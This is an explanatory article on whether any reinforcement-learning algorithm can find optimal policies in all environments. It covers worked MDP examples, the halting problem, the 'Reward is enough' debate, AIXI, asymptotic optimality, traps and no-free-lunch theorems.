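# Can the right policy optimisation algorithm find the optimal policy in every environment?

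## What is claimed when policy optimisation is said to solve any problem?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, the world outside it responds, and a number called the reward measures how well things are going. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many problems can be described this way. For example, a chess program can earn a point for each win, and a heating controller can lose one for each unit of fuel it uses. A common argument is that if every problem is a matter of collecting reward, and there is always a best way to collect it, then a good enough method for finding that way ought to solve every problem.

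Parts of this claim are true. We need some vocabulary to see which parts, and the quickest way to learn it is to solve one very small problem completely.

### A machine with two states

A workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn each morning. The operator sees its condition and picks one of two actions.

| State | Action | Reward that day | State next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run gently | 2 | good |
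| good | run hard | 3 | worn |
| worn | run | 1 | worn |
| worn | repair | 0 | good |

The table describes an environment, which is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward based on the actions and observations so far. In this table, every probability is 0 or 1. A policy is a rule that maps each history (the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far) to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Run hard when the machine is good and never repair it" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss every morning.

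This environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), an especially simple kind of environment. The operator sees the state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the action. If a casing hid the wear and the operator had to infer it, the machine would be a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In general, what happens next in an environment may depend on anything in the history.

To compare policies, we add up their rewards, but because the machine runs forever, the plain sum is infinite for almost every policy. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts 0.9 times as much as today's and the next day's counts 0.81 times as much, so an endless stream of 2s adds up to 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A policy's value is its expected total reward, discounted in this way.

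The greedy policy always runs the machine hard and never repairs it. From the worn state it earns 1 a day forever, which is worth 10. From the good state it earns 3 and leaves the machine worn, which is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. In both states, changing the action for one day and then returning to the old policy does better. Running gently from the good state is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and repairing from the worn state is worth 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Making both changes permanent gives a policy worth 20 from the good state and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from the worn state. Changing either action back for a day doesn't improve this policy, since running hard from the good state is worth 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2 and running the worn machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2.

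It follows that no policy of any kind does better. If another policy departs from the new one on finitely many days, undoing its departures one at a time, starting with the last, never lowers its value. A policy that keeps departing forever can't do better either, because everything after day n is worth at most 0.9ⁿ × 30, which shrinks towards zero. The new policy is therefore an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher value in the given environment. This depends on the discount factor. At 0.4, the greedy policy has the higher value, with about 3.67 from the good state against 3.33 for gentle running.

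The hand calculation was a run of a policy optimisation algorithm, which is a procedure that searches for a policy with high value, using either a description of the environment (here, the table) or interaction with it. Textbooks call this algorithm policy iteration. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, it stops at an optimal policy, because there are only finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, and each round before the last finds a better one. This theorem covers a large class of problems, which makes the general claim sound plausible.

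### What no program can decide

The general claim is about algorithms, so it also depends on what algorithms can compute. A problem is computable if some program always halts with the correct answer or, when the answer is a number with endless decimals, with an approximation as accurate as requested. Many well-defined problems are not computable in this sense. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

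Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day. A general test would have to inspect the code, and an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no such test works for all programs. Suppose one did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the test to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D loops forever if the test's output is "stops", and stops if the output is "loops". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test is wrong about D. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a proposed universal method to construct a case on which that method fails.

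The halting problem can still be solved in a weaker sense. A program can start with the guess "never stops", run the program in question, and change the guess if that program halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually correct in every case, but no general method can tell when it is final. Problems are called limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer in this way.

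### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any problem can be written as an environment with a reward.
2. Every such environment has an optimal policy.
3. A policy optimisation algorithm finds the optimal policy.
4. So the right policy optimisation algorithm solves any problem.

Established researchers have put forward versions of the opening premise. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal (McGill University course slides, 2022). Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, likewise describes the exchange between agent and environment as a setting in which "seemingly any kind of goal directed problem can be framed". The qualifier "seemingly" is appropriate because nobody has a complete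 list of problems against which to check the claim.

The premise that every environment has an optimal policy needs conditions. Suppose an agent names any positive whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. A larger number would always have earned more, so there is no optimal policy, only ε-optimal ones, whose value is within ε of the supremum. Finitely many actions, bounded rewards and discounting together rule out such cases. These conditions are modest, and the premise holds for most environments of interest.

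The trouble comes with "finds". Four different claims hide behind steps 2 to 4:

- Each environment has its own optimal policy.
- One policy is optimal in all environments: a universal policy.
- One algorithm, given a description of any environment, returns its optimal policy: a universal solver.
- One algorithm learns to act optimally in any environment by interacting with it: a universal learner.

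Step 2 means only that each environment has its own optimal policy. It doesn't imply that a universal policy exists, or that there is a universal solver or a universal learner, one of which Step 4 requires.

No universal policy exists, because a single policy can't be optimal on both of the following machines. Suppose the workshop machine's buttons have lost their labels and can be told apart only as left and right. The left button runs a good machine gently on one machine and hard on a second, otherwise identical one. Each machine has an optimal policy, worth 20. On the first morning, though, the history is empty and the machines look alike, so any single policy presses left with the same probability on both. Pressing the wrong button first caps the value at 19.2, so the policy's values on the two machines add up to at most 39.2, and it gets no more than 19.6 on at least one of them.

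A learner does better here because the reward from its first press, 2 or 3, reveals which machine it has. It can then act optimally, having lost at most 0.8. A learning algorithm is itself a policy, since it maps histories to actions, so we can only hope for a universal learner if we let it lose some reward at the start and make up for it by being right later. But if one spell of hard running wrecks the machines and makes every later reward 0, the wrong first press yields 3 instead of 20, and nothing the learner finds out afterwards recovers the difference. A trap is a situation like this, where an action loses value that no later action can recover. One pair of machines with one trap is enough to rule out a universal learner, at least if "optimal" means optimal from the first press.

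The universal solver has the description in front of it and needs no experiments, so traps do not trouble it. The halting problem does. Pick any program P and build this environment. On the first day the agent either takes half a point and ends the game, or waits. If it waits, the environment runs P one step a day and pays a full point on the day P halts, if that day ever comes. Let value be the plain sum of rewards, with no discounting. If P halts, waiting is optimal. If it never halts, taking the half point is. So every environment in this family has an optimal policy, and a very simple one, yet an algorithm that returned the optimal policy for every P would solve the halting problem. (Discounting defuses this particular example, because a point that arrives late enough is worth less than half a point today, and the solver need only look so far ahead.)

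The same family shows that the phrase "the right algorithm" is ambiguous. For each P, one of two one-line programs, "wait" or "take the half point", prints the correct policy. If someone who already knows the answer may choose a different algorithm for each environment, then a right algorithm trivially exists for every environment in the family. The claim is interesting only if the algorithm must be chosen before the environment.

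### "Reward is enough"

The best-known claim close to the strong version comes from *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It proposes that perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence can all be seen as serving a single goal, "the maximisation of reward". The paper uses the formal setting above, with a single numerical reward and an environment that may depend on the whole history. It argues that a rich environment makes many abilities necessary for even a simple goal. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. An agent given one point for every round pebble it collects might study tides or start a company to collect more pebbles.

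"Reward is Enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from the weaker claim that any behaviour can be induced by rewarding it directly, for example with a reward for each grammatical sentence. The hypothesis is that the abilities associated with intelligence arise without being directly rewarded, and that many different rewards can produce them. It also concerns one agent in one complex environment, so it is narrower than a claim about all environments.

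"Reward is enough" describes learning by trial and error as the most general and scalable way to maximise reward. It also conjectures that powerful learning agents in complex environments will "in practice" develop sophisticated intelligence. If so, it argues, this is a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence. Its main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward was +1 for winning and −1 for losing at the end of a game. AlphaZero discovered new openings in Go, and the same method learned different skills suited to chess and shogi. This is good evidence that one algorithm can work in several environments, but all of them are board games with exact rules and an unambiguous winner. The article concedes that its examples are far narrower than the environments that animals face.

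Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of how much experience a learner needs, and they grant that "one may construct artificial environments in which learning will fail". They set aside the question of how an agent should maximise reward effectively, and they define a good agent as one that performs well at it, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Their hypothesis therefore assumes step 3 and concerns what would follow from it. They also give a natural example of a trap, in which a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Knowledge of that kind cannot come from experience. The remaining claim is much narrower than universality, since it covers only a learner that acts well, in practice, in environments resembling the natural world.

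### The replies

Some critics found too little in the hypothesis to disagree with. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed it as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained of repeated assertion in place of specific evidence. This criticism has some merit, because if any successful behaviour counts as maximising some reward, observing success confirms nothing. But the pebble example makes a risky prediction, that broad abilities will appear under rewards chosen without those abilities in mind. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023), a journal article, makes a milder complaint and looks to animal learning for guidance on questions the hypothesis leaves open. One of these, which reinforcement learning algorithm the agent should use, is step 3.

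The most detailed reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), disputes the opening premise. It argues that many problems have several conflicting objectives and that combining them into one number loses information. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the lopsided plans scores at least 5, while the balanced plan scores 4. No weighting selects the balanced plan, though a sensible person might want it. Some preferences can't be represented by any single number, such as the paper's example of a lexicographic ordering, in which the slightest gain on the first objective outweighs every gain on the second. Silver and colleagues had defended the single reward on the ground that a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself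 a special case of n rewards, with n = 1.

The three-plan example counts against weighted sums more than against single rewards. Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history, so a designer could pay out the smaller of the two totals at the end, and the balanced plan would win. But even a reward of this kind cannot represent lexicographic preferences over continuous quantities, so "any problem" in step 1 is too strong as it stands. The critics accept much of the rest, including that a single reward suffices for learning and for imitation, though they think that building general intelligence this way would be unsafe even if it worked. Using several rewards does not solve the problem with step 3, because one reward is a special case of many, and anything no algorithm can do with one reward is also impossible for the wider class.

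Glukhov (2022) rejects the framework more thoroughly. He traces it to radical behaviourism and to the economic view of people as maximisers of gain, and argues that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, perception, language and much else. Silver and colleagues had already responded to the comparison with behaviourism in the original article, where they said that reinforcement learning lets the agent build and use internal state. Glukhov's objection is mostly about what explains intelligence in people and animals, so one could accept it entirely and still think that the right algorithm would solve any problem posed as a reward.

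### What the authors have claimed since

Silver and Sutton, two of the four authors, have since become bolder about algorithms. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents with superhuman abilities that learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, over long streams of experience and with rewards based on measurable things such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. The 2021 article left room for undiscovered algorithms, but they now believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. A proof checker, like a game of Go, gives an exact result every time. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents of this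 type never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality.

They have become more guarded about reward itself. They now say "there is an argument" that a single signal could produce broadly capable intelligence, and they concede that a single fixed signal does not look like enough for an AI that users can steer. They suggest a reward function that adapts to the user's goals and feedback, but acknowledge that it would not guarantee perfect alignment. In their conclusion, they promise superhuman capability "in many domains" rather than in all of them.

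The companies that followed are described in less restrained language. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found a London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sequoia Capital, an investor, advertises a "superlearner" driven by the world's most powerful reinforcement learning algorithms. By September the firm was valued at $5 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, described its plan as building superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Taken literally, "all knowledge" is close to a universal learner, but these statements are a founder's ambition and an investor's marketing, and it would be unfair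 to judge them as theorems.

Sutton has taken a different approach, founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If they are right, we should not expect an agent in the real world ever to find the optimal policy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the right algorithm finds the best policy and can then stop learning.

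### Universal artificial intelligence

The claim about every environment, in the mathematical sense, comes from Marcus Hutter's programme of universal artificial intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as apparently the first sound and complete theory of an optimal agent in "an arbitrary computable but unknown environment". Its central object is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of all such environments. Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and says that it could learn any learnable task.

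"Learnable" is an important qualification there. Hutter reports that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and better in some (Pareto optimality), and that a variant of AIXI eventually does as well as a fully informed agent in suitable environments. He does not say that AIXI acts optimally everywhere from the start. Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee, as the fragile twin machines show. A policy that presses left first and then acts as well as it can is worth 20 on one machine and 3 on the other. No policy can raise one of those values without lowering the other, so this policy is Pareto optimal, and so is its mirror image, which presses right first.

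Hutter does not offer a program either. He calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because it is only limit-computable. Legg, whose doctoral thesis Hutter supervised, acknowledges that the theory assumes infinite computational resources and that convergence to optimal behaviour holds only in settings "where this is at all possible for a general agent". When he wrote, stronger results showing that AIXI converges quickly were impossible in some settings and open questions in others.

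## Can one policy be optimal in every environment?

Almost every environment that people care about has its own optimal policy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, assumes finitely many actions and percepts (a percept is one observation together with its reward), bounded rewards and discounting. The environment can otherwise be random, have hidden state, or depend on everything that has happened in it.

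The proof relies on discounting, which makes rewards in the distant future count for little. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many deterministic ways to act over m days, so one of them, the m-day plan, collects the most reward. The amount that later rewards can add shrinks to zero as m grows, so longer plans come ever closer to the best attainable value. Infinitely many of these plans must open with the same action, because there are only finitely many actions. Among those, infinitely many also agree on how to respond to each possible first percept, and the same argument applies at every later step. Taking the agreed action at every step gives a single policy, and its value is the best attainable.

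Without discounting, there may be no optimal policy even when the agent has only two actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment much like the number-naming game, except that the agent can only "wait" or "take". The agent is rewarded only the first time it takes, and the reward on day t is 1 − 1/t. Taking a day later always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the average reward is still below 1 and taking on some later day would earn more. With a discount factor of 0.9, there is an optimal policy, which is to take on day 4.

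Wyeth and Hutter's general condition is continuity. A way of scoring histories is continuous if a long enough opening stretch determines the score of the whole history to any desired accuracy. In their example, the score after a thousand days of waiting could still turn out to be 0 or 0.999, so the scoring isn't continuous. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are always continuous.

### One decision, two worlds

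The unlabelled workshop machines showed that no single policy is optimal in every environment. An example that Leike takes from Hutter shows this with very little setup, and also shows how much any policy can guarantee.

In world A, action a leads to heaven, a reward of 1 every day forever, and action b leads to hell, a reward of 0 every day forever. In world B, action a leads to hell and action b leads to heaven. Nothing the agent does after the first day matters. We rescale values so that heaven is worth 1 and hell is worth 0.

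Suppose a policy takes action a on the first day with probability p. Its value is p in world A and 1 − p in world B. The two values add up to 1, so at least one of them is no higher than 1/2. Flipping a fair coin guarantees an expected value of 1/2 in both worlds, and no policy guarantees more. With ten actions and ten worlds, each with a different action leading to heaven, the best guarantee drops to 1/10.

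The history is empty on the first day, so a policy can only set the number p. The argument holds however p is computed, even by an oracle that solves the halting problem. The agent does not know which of the two worlds it is in, and no algorithm can work that out from an empty history. Hearing from a reliable source that world A has a probability of 0.9 would help, but that is new information rather than a better algorithm. An agent that relies on it by always taking action a still gets nothing in world B.

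Leike uses the example to show that regret can grow at a constant rate. Regret after m days is the total reward that the best policy for the environment would have collected, minus what the agent collected, with no discounting. Always starting with action a gives a regret of 0 in world A and m in world B, while the coin flip gives m/2 in both. For a gambler with k slot machines of unknown quality, good algorithms keep the worst-case regret after m pulls to roughly √(km), so with ten machines and a million pulls the average loss per pull is a fraction of one per cent. This is possible because the gambler can switch machines after a bad pull, whereas an agent that chooses the wrong first action here loses all the later reward too.

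### Pareto optimality

Since no policy can be best everywhere, theorists have looked for weaker standards that still separate good policies from bad ones. An early one was Pareto optimality, which Hutter proved that AIXI meets. Leike proves that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

A policy that presses the left button for ten days and the right button from then on may do far better in many environments than one that always presses left. To dominate the always-left policy, and so show that it isn't Pareto optimal, the switching policy must also do no worse in any environment. But it does worse in an environment where nothing happens for ten days and then, on the eleventh, pressing left leads to heaven and pressing right leads to hell.

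The same construction works for any two policies that ever behave differently. There is a shortest history, reachable under both, at which their action probabilities differ. Because probabilities add up to 1, the policy we are defending must give some action a higher probability there than the rival does. We build an environment that produces the percepts of that history, then sends the agent to heaven if it has followed the history and now takes that action, and to hell otherwise. The defended policy has the higher value in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. The environment stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even when neither policy is.

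Hutter's theorem remains true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from a brick resting on the left button.

### Weighted averages

A stricter standard is to achieve the highest weighted average value across environments, where every environment has a positive weight. The weights are called a prior, and a policy that meets this standard is Bayes-optimal for that prior. If world A has a weight of 0.7 and world B has a weight of 0.3, the best choice is action a, with an average value of 0.7. AIXI is by definition Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

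Whether a policy counts as optimal depends on the prior, and Leike shows that a bad prior can make the Bayes-optimal agent follow a bad policy. The construction starts with any computable deterministic policy, called the dogma. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys the dogma, but sends the agent to hell the first time it disobeys. The prior puts 99% of the weight on the twins and 1% on the originals. While the agent obeys, it sees nothing that distinguishes an environment from its twin, so their relative weights never change. Disobeying therefore has a 99% chance of leading to hell, and its expected value is at most 0.01. The Bayes-optimal agent obeys for as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than that.

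Like AIXI, this agent gives positive weight to every environment in the class, and it maximises expected reward without error. Leike chooses dogmas bad enough to give versions of AIXI whose average value under some other reasonable prior is close to the worst possible. Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, but we can predict very little about how well an agent will do from knowing only that it is Bayes-optimal.

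### Optimality in the long run

Leike considers eight candidate standards and concludes that only asymptotic optimality is non-trivial, independent of a prior and applicable to environments in general. Early mistakes don't count against the agent under this standard, because at each moment we compare the value the agent will get, given the history it has actually produced, with the best value any policy could get from there.

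*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of asymptotic optimality. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n days shrinks to zero as n grows. An agent that meets only the weak standard may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

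Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy meets the strong standard for the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. The argument can be illustrated with a discount factor of 0.9 and a simple environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. If the agent is about to press down three days in a row, its value is at most 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, well short of the 0.5 it would get from pressing up. A strongly optimal agent can start such a run only finitely often, so from some day T on, it never starts one.

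A second environment has a vault. It matches the plain one until day T, and after that, pressing down three times in a row opens the vault. The third press pays 1, and so does every later press of down. The agent never opens the vault, so its history is the same in both environments and it never gets more than 0.5, while pressing down forever would be worth at least 0.9² = 0.81 from any day after T. This gap never closes, so the agent isn't strongly optimal after all. It misses the vault because it had to give up long experiments to be strongly optimal in the plain environment.

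This problem is worse for Bayesian agents. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. A Bayesian agent explores only while it expects exploring to increase its reward, and at some point it stops. In Leike's version of the proof, the environment then changes and the agent forgoes half of the maximum possible value forever.

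An agent can meet the weak standard when rewards are discounted by a fixed factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits its history. On day t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of random actions lasting about log t days. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million days, but they continue forever and grow longer. Eventually one of them matches the truly optimal behaviour, by chance, for long enough to rule out any model that was reducing the agent's value.

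This works only if the agent is not too far-sighted. Suppose the weight on day k is 1/(k(k + 1)). The weight remaining from day t onwards is then 1/t, and half of it lies beyond day 2t. To find out whether a long experiment would pay, the agent may have to experiment from day t to day 2t, which is half of its life so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this discounting no policy in their setting meets even the weak standard. (They also prove that no computable policy meets it under any discounting, by building an environment from the agent's own program.)

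### What randomness changes

In the vault argument, the builder of the environment needs to know a day T after which the agent runs no more long experiments. A deterministic agent has such a day, but a randomised one may not. Leike stresses that these impossibility results hold only for deterministic policies.

Suppose that in the plain environment the agent presses down on day t with probability 1/∛t, with a fresh toss each day. This probability falls to zero, so late in its life the agent's expected loss is always tiny, whatever it pressed yesterday. But the chance of three downs in a row starting on day t is about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 the agent presses down three times in a row infinitely often. It is therefore strongly optimal in the plain environment and would still discover the vault. A deterministic agent can't do both, because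 when it is about to press down three times, the loss is certain and already counts against its value.

The best-known randomised learner is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The agent gives each candidate environment a weight and updates the weights on new evidence. It draws a candidate at random according to the weights, acts as if that candidate were the true environment for long enough to cover most of the remaining discount weight, and then draws again. If the candidate overestimates the rewards, the agent receives less than expected and the candidate loses weight. If it underestimates them, acting on it may produce no evidence against it, but it loses weight whenever the agent acts on a better candidate and does well. Leike proves that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment in the class, including random ones, with no special condition on the discounting.

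This still falls short of the strong standard, because the agent commits to each draw for a stretch of time. In Leike's counterexample, a two-step detour might have begun to lead somewhere valuable at any moment. The agent can never rule that out, so it takes the detour infinitely often. Halfway along, it is committed to another wasted step, which lowers its value by at least 0.045 when the discount factor is 0.9. The expected gap from the optimal value vanishes only because the detours become rarer.

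Leike expected that Thompson sampling could meet the strong standard if it drew a new sample at every step, given strong assumptions about discounting. A later agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), does meet it. Inq's value approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, which is a larger class than the one in Lattimore and Hutter's proof. Inq is more likely to experiment when it expects to learn more about its environment by doing so.

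Inq's guarantee doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, because Inq randomises, while Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that returns one definite action for each history. Inq also requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the number of days needed to cover, say, 99% of the remaining discount weight never exceeds some fixed limit. At a discount factor of 0.9 that number is always 44. Under the 1/(k(k + 1)) weights it grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the guarantee doesn't cover the far-sighted agents for whom even weak optimality was impossible. Without randomness, a bounded horizon would not have been enough, since the vault argument also works at 0.9.

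### Why traps spoil the guarantee

Asymptotic optimality compares the reward an agent earns with the most that any policy could still earn from the agent's current position. This makes every policy strongly asymptotically optimal in worlds A and B. An agent in hell earns nothing, but no policy could earn anything from there, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

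The standard can also force an agent into a trap. Suppose an environment pays 0.5 a day until the agent presses a red button, which permanently changes the daily reward to 1 in the prize world and to 0 in the bomb world. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in the prize world must eventually press with probability 1, since otherwise it would have some chance of falling 0.5 short forever. It has the same history in the bomb world before pressing, so it presses there too and earns 0 from then on. It then counts as optimal, because no action can earn more. An agent that never presses earns 0.5 a day in both worlds but fails the standard in the prize world.

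Both Thompson sampling and Inq press the button if their candidate environments include these two worlds, though they could delay doing so. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that first presses on day 50 of the bomb world loses less than 0.003 of its value as measured on day one, but all the value it could still have obtained as measured on day 50.

One response is to assume that there are no traps. Leike calls an environment recoverable if, for large t, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until day t and then switches to the optimal policy can expect almost as much discounted reward from then on as an agent that behaved optimally all along. In recoverable environments, with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has an average regret per day that goes to zero. This guarantee covers the reward collected over a lifetime, but recoverability is a strong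 assumption. With a fixed discount factor, the agent's horizon never grows, so a ten-day journey back from a mistake takes away the same share of its value on day one million as on day one. An environment may therefore not be recoverable even if the agent can always get back to where it was. Discount weights that fall slowly enough for the horizon to keep growing avoid this difficulty.

Another response is to give the agent an adviser who knows the environment well enough to avoid disasters. This can work in a finite MDP, but not in general. Suppose the agent chooses a or b each day until it decides to commit. It then receives rewards for as many days as it spent choosing, at a rate equal to the share of a's among its choices in one world, or the share of b's in another. A sensible adviser avoids any single step that does great and lasting harm, and picks a best action at least half of the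 time. One wrong letter loses only about one day's reward, so an adviser who tosses a coin between a and b is still sensible, but the advice doesn't reveal which world the agent is in. The agent learns which letter counted only after it has committed. If the share of a's is x, the agent gets rewards at rate x in one world and 1 − x in the other, so it can guarantee a rate of no more than half, as with the coin flip between worlds A and B.

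### The price of weighing the risk

A Bayes-optimal agent presses the red button if it gives the prize world a probability above 1/2, and otherwise leaves it alone. Bayes-optimality is still well defined in environments with traps, but a Bayes-optimal policy is much harder to compute there.

Suppose the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs with a probability for each. If none of them contains a trap, a form of Thompson sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in the long run, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the list. If there are traps, this method fails because it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is then NP-hard, even when every MDP on the list is deterministic. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

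A logic puzzle with n switches and N conditions shows where the difficulty comes from. Each condition has the form "switch 3 is on or switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on", and deciding whether some setting of the switches meets all the conditions is a standard NP-hard problem. Suppose the agent sets one switch a day, irrevocably and without feedback, in one of N equally likely environments, each with a different one of the conditions. After day n, the agent goes to heaven if its settings meet its environment's condition and to hell otherwise. If discounting is so slight that the first n days hardly count, the Bayes-optimal value is the largest share of the conditions that a single setting can meet. This value is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1 − 1/N if it has none. An algorithm that always came within less than 1/N of the best value would therefore solve the puzzle.

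If the agent could reset the switches after a failure, its task would be easy. It would only need to find out which condition applied and then meet it.

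## What do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out?

According to the best-known no-free-lunch theorem, no method of searching a list for its best item beats any other when we average over every possible list. This holds even though such a search has no traps. The searcher can try any candidate after any other, and a bad choice wastes only one test. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that a universal algorithm can't exist.

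### Eight functions

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem in 1997. It concerns black-box optimisation, where an algorithm looks for the highest value of a function and can learn about the function only by evaluating it at points it chooses. In policy optimisation, the points are policies and the function gives each policy's value. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) restates the assumptions. The numbers of points and possible values are finite, and the algorithm never evaluates a point twice. Its score is a uniform average, which counts every function from the points to the values equally.

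The smallest useful case has three points, each with a value of 0 or 1. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions, written as 000, 001 and so on. Suppose an algorithm makes two evaluations and succeeds if it finds a 1. If it tries the first point and then the second, it fails only on 000 and 001, so it succeeds on six of the eight functions. If it tries the third point and then the first, it fails only on 000 and 010, so it again succeeds on six.

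Using the first result to choose the second point doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm starts in the middle, then goes right if it found a 0 and left if it found a 1. It succeeds at once on the four functions with a 1 in the middle. Two of the other four have a 1 on the right, so the total is still six.

The general proof uses the same kind of counting. Whatever values an algorithm has found so far, the functions that fit them are split evenly among the possible values at any unvisited point. The next value is therefore equally likely to be any of these, whichever new point the algorithm evaluates. Across all functions, every algorithm encounters each sequence of values equally often, so any measure of performance that depends only on this sequence has the same average for all algorithms. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a hill-climbing algorithm takes as long, on average, to find the maximum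 as one that goes downhill.

The ban on repeated evaluations is necessary because an algorithm that tests the same point twice finds a 1 in only four of the eight functions. The theorem does not count the time an algorithm spends choosing which points to test.

### Shuffled problems

Algorithms can be equal even when the average covers only some functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all algorithms are equal by every measure on a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points gives a function that is also in the set.

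The set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation, and finding the 1 takes two evaluations on average, whatever order an algorithm tries the points in. If we remove 001, the set is no longer closed. Trying the first point and then the second now takes 1.5 evaluations on average, while starting with the third point takes 2.5. The theorem guarantees only that at least one performance measure separates the algorithms on a set that isn't closed, so other measures may not. Igel and Toussaint later extended the result to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms are then equal exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability.

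Natural sets of problems are rarely closed under permutation, because their points are related to each other. Suppose we test ten doses of a drug that works above some unknown threshold, and record a 1 for each dose that works and a 0 for each that doesn't. In order of dose, the results are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so there are eleven possible functions, including the one where no dose works. Testing the highest dose first finds a 1 in ten of the eleven, and testing the lowest first finds a 1 in only one. To close the set under permutation, we would have to add functions like the one where only the third and seventh doses work, until we had all 1,024.

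The same is true of policies. Suppose an agent presses left or right on each of two days and sees a red or green light in between. A policy specifies the first press and a response to each colour, so there are eight policies. In a deterministic environment, each first press always leads to the same colour, so two policies that differ only in their response to the other colour have the same value. In one such environment, one of these pairs is worth 1 and the other six policies are worth 0. If we shuffle the values so that the two 1s belong to policies with different first presses, no deterministic environment matches the result. The set of value functions therefore isn't closed under shuffling, and an agent that notices the colour of the light can avoid testing two policies that must have the same value.

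There is some disagreement about whether the theorems apply to continuous search spaces. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, treats continuous optimisation as a clear case where they don't. Everitt and colleagues report that the answer depends on how one generalises the theorems to infinite domains.

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a learner receives labelled examples and predicts the labels of new ones. It usually doesn't choose its examples, and it aims for accurate predictions rather than high values. Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning in the 1990s, before the theorem for optimisation.

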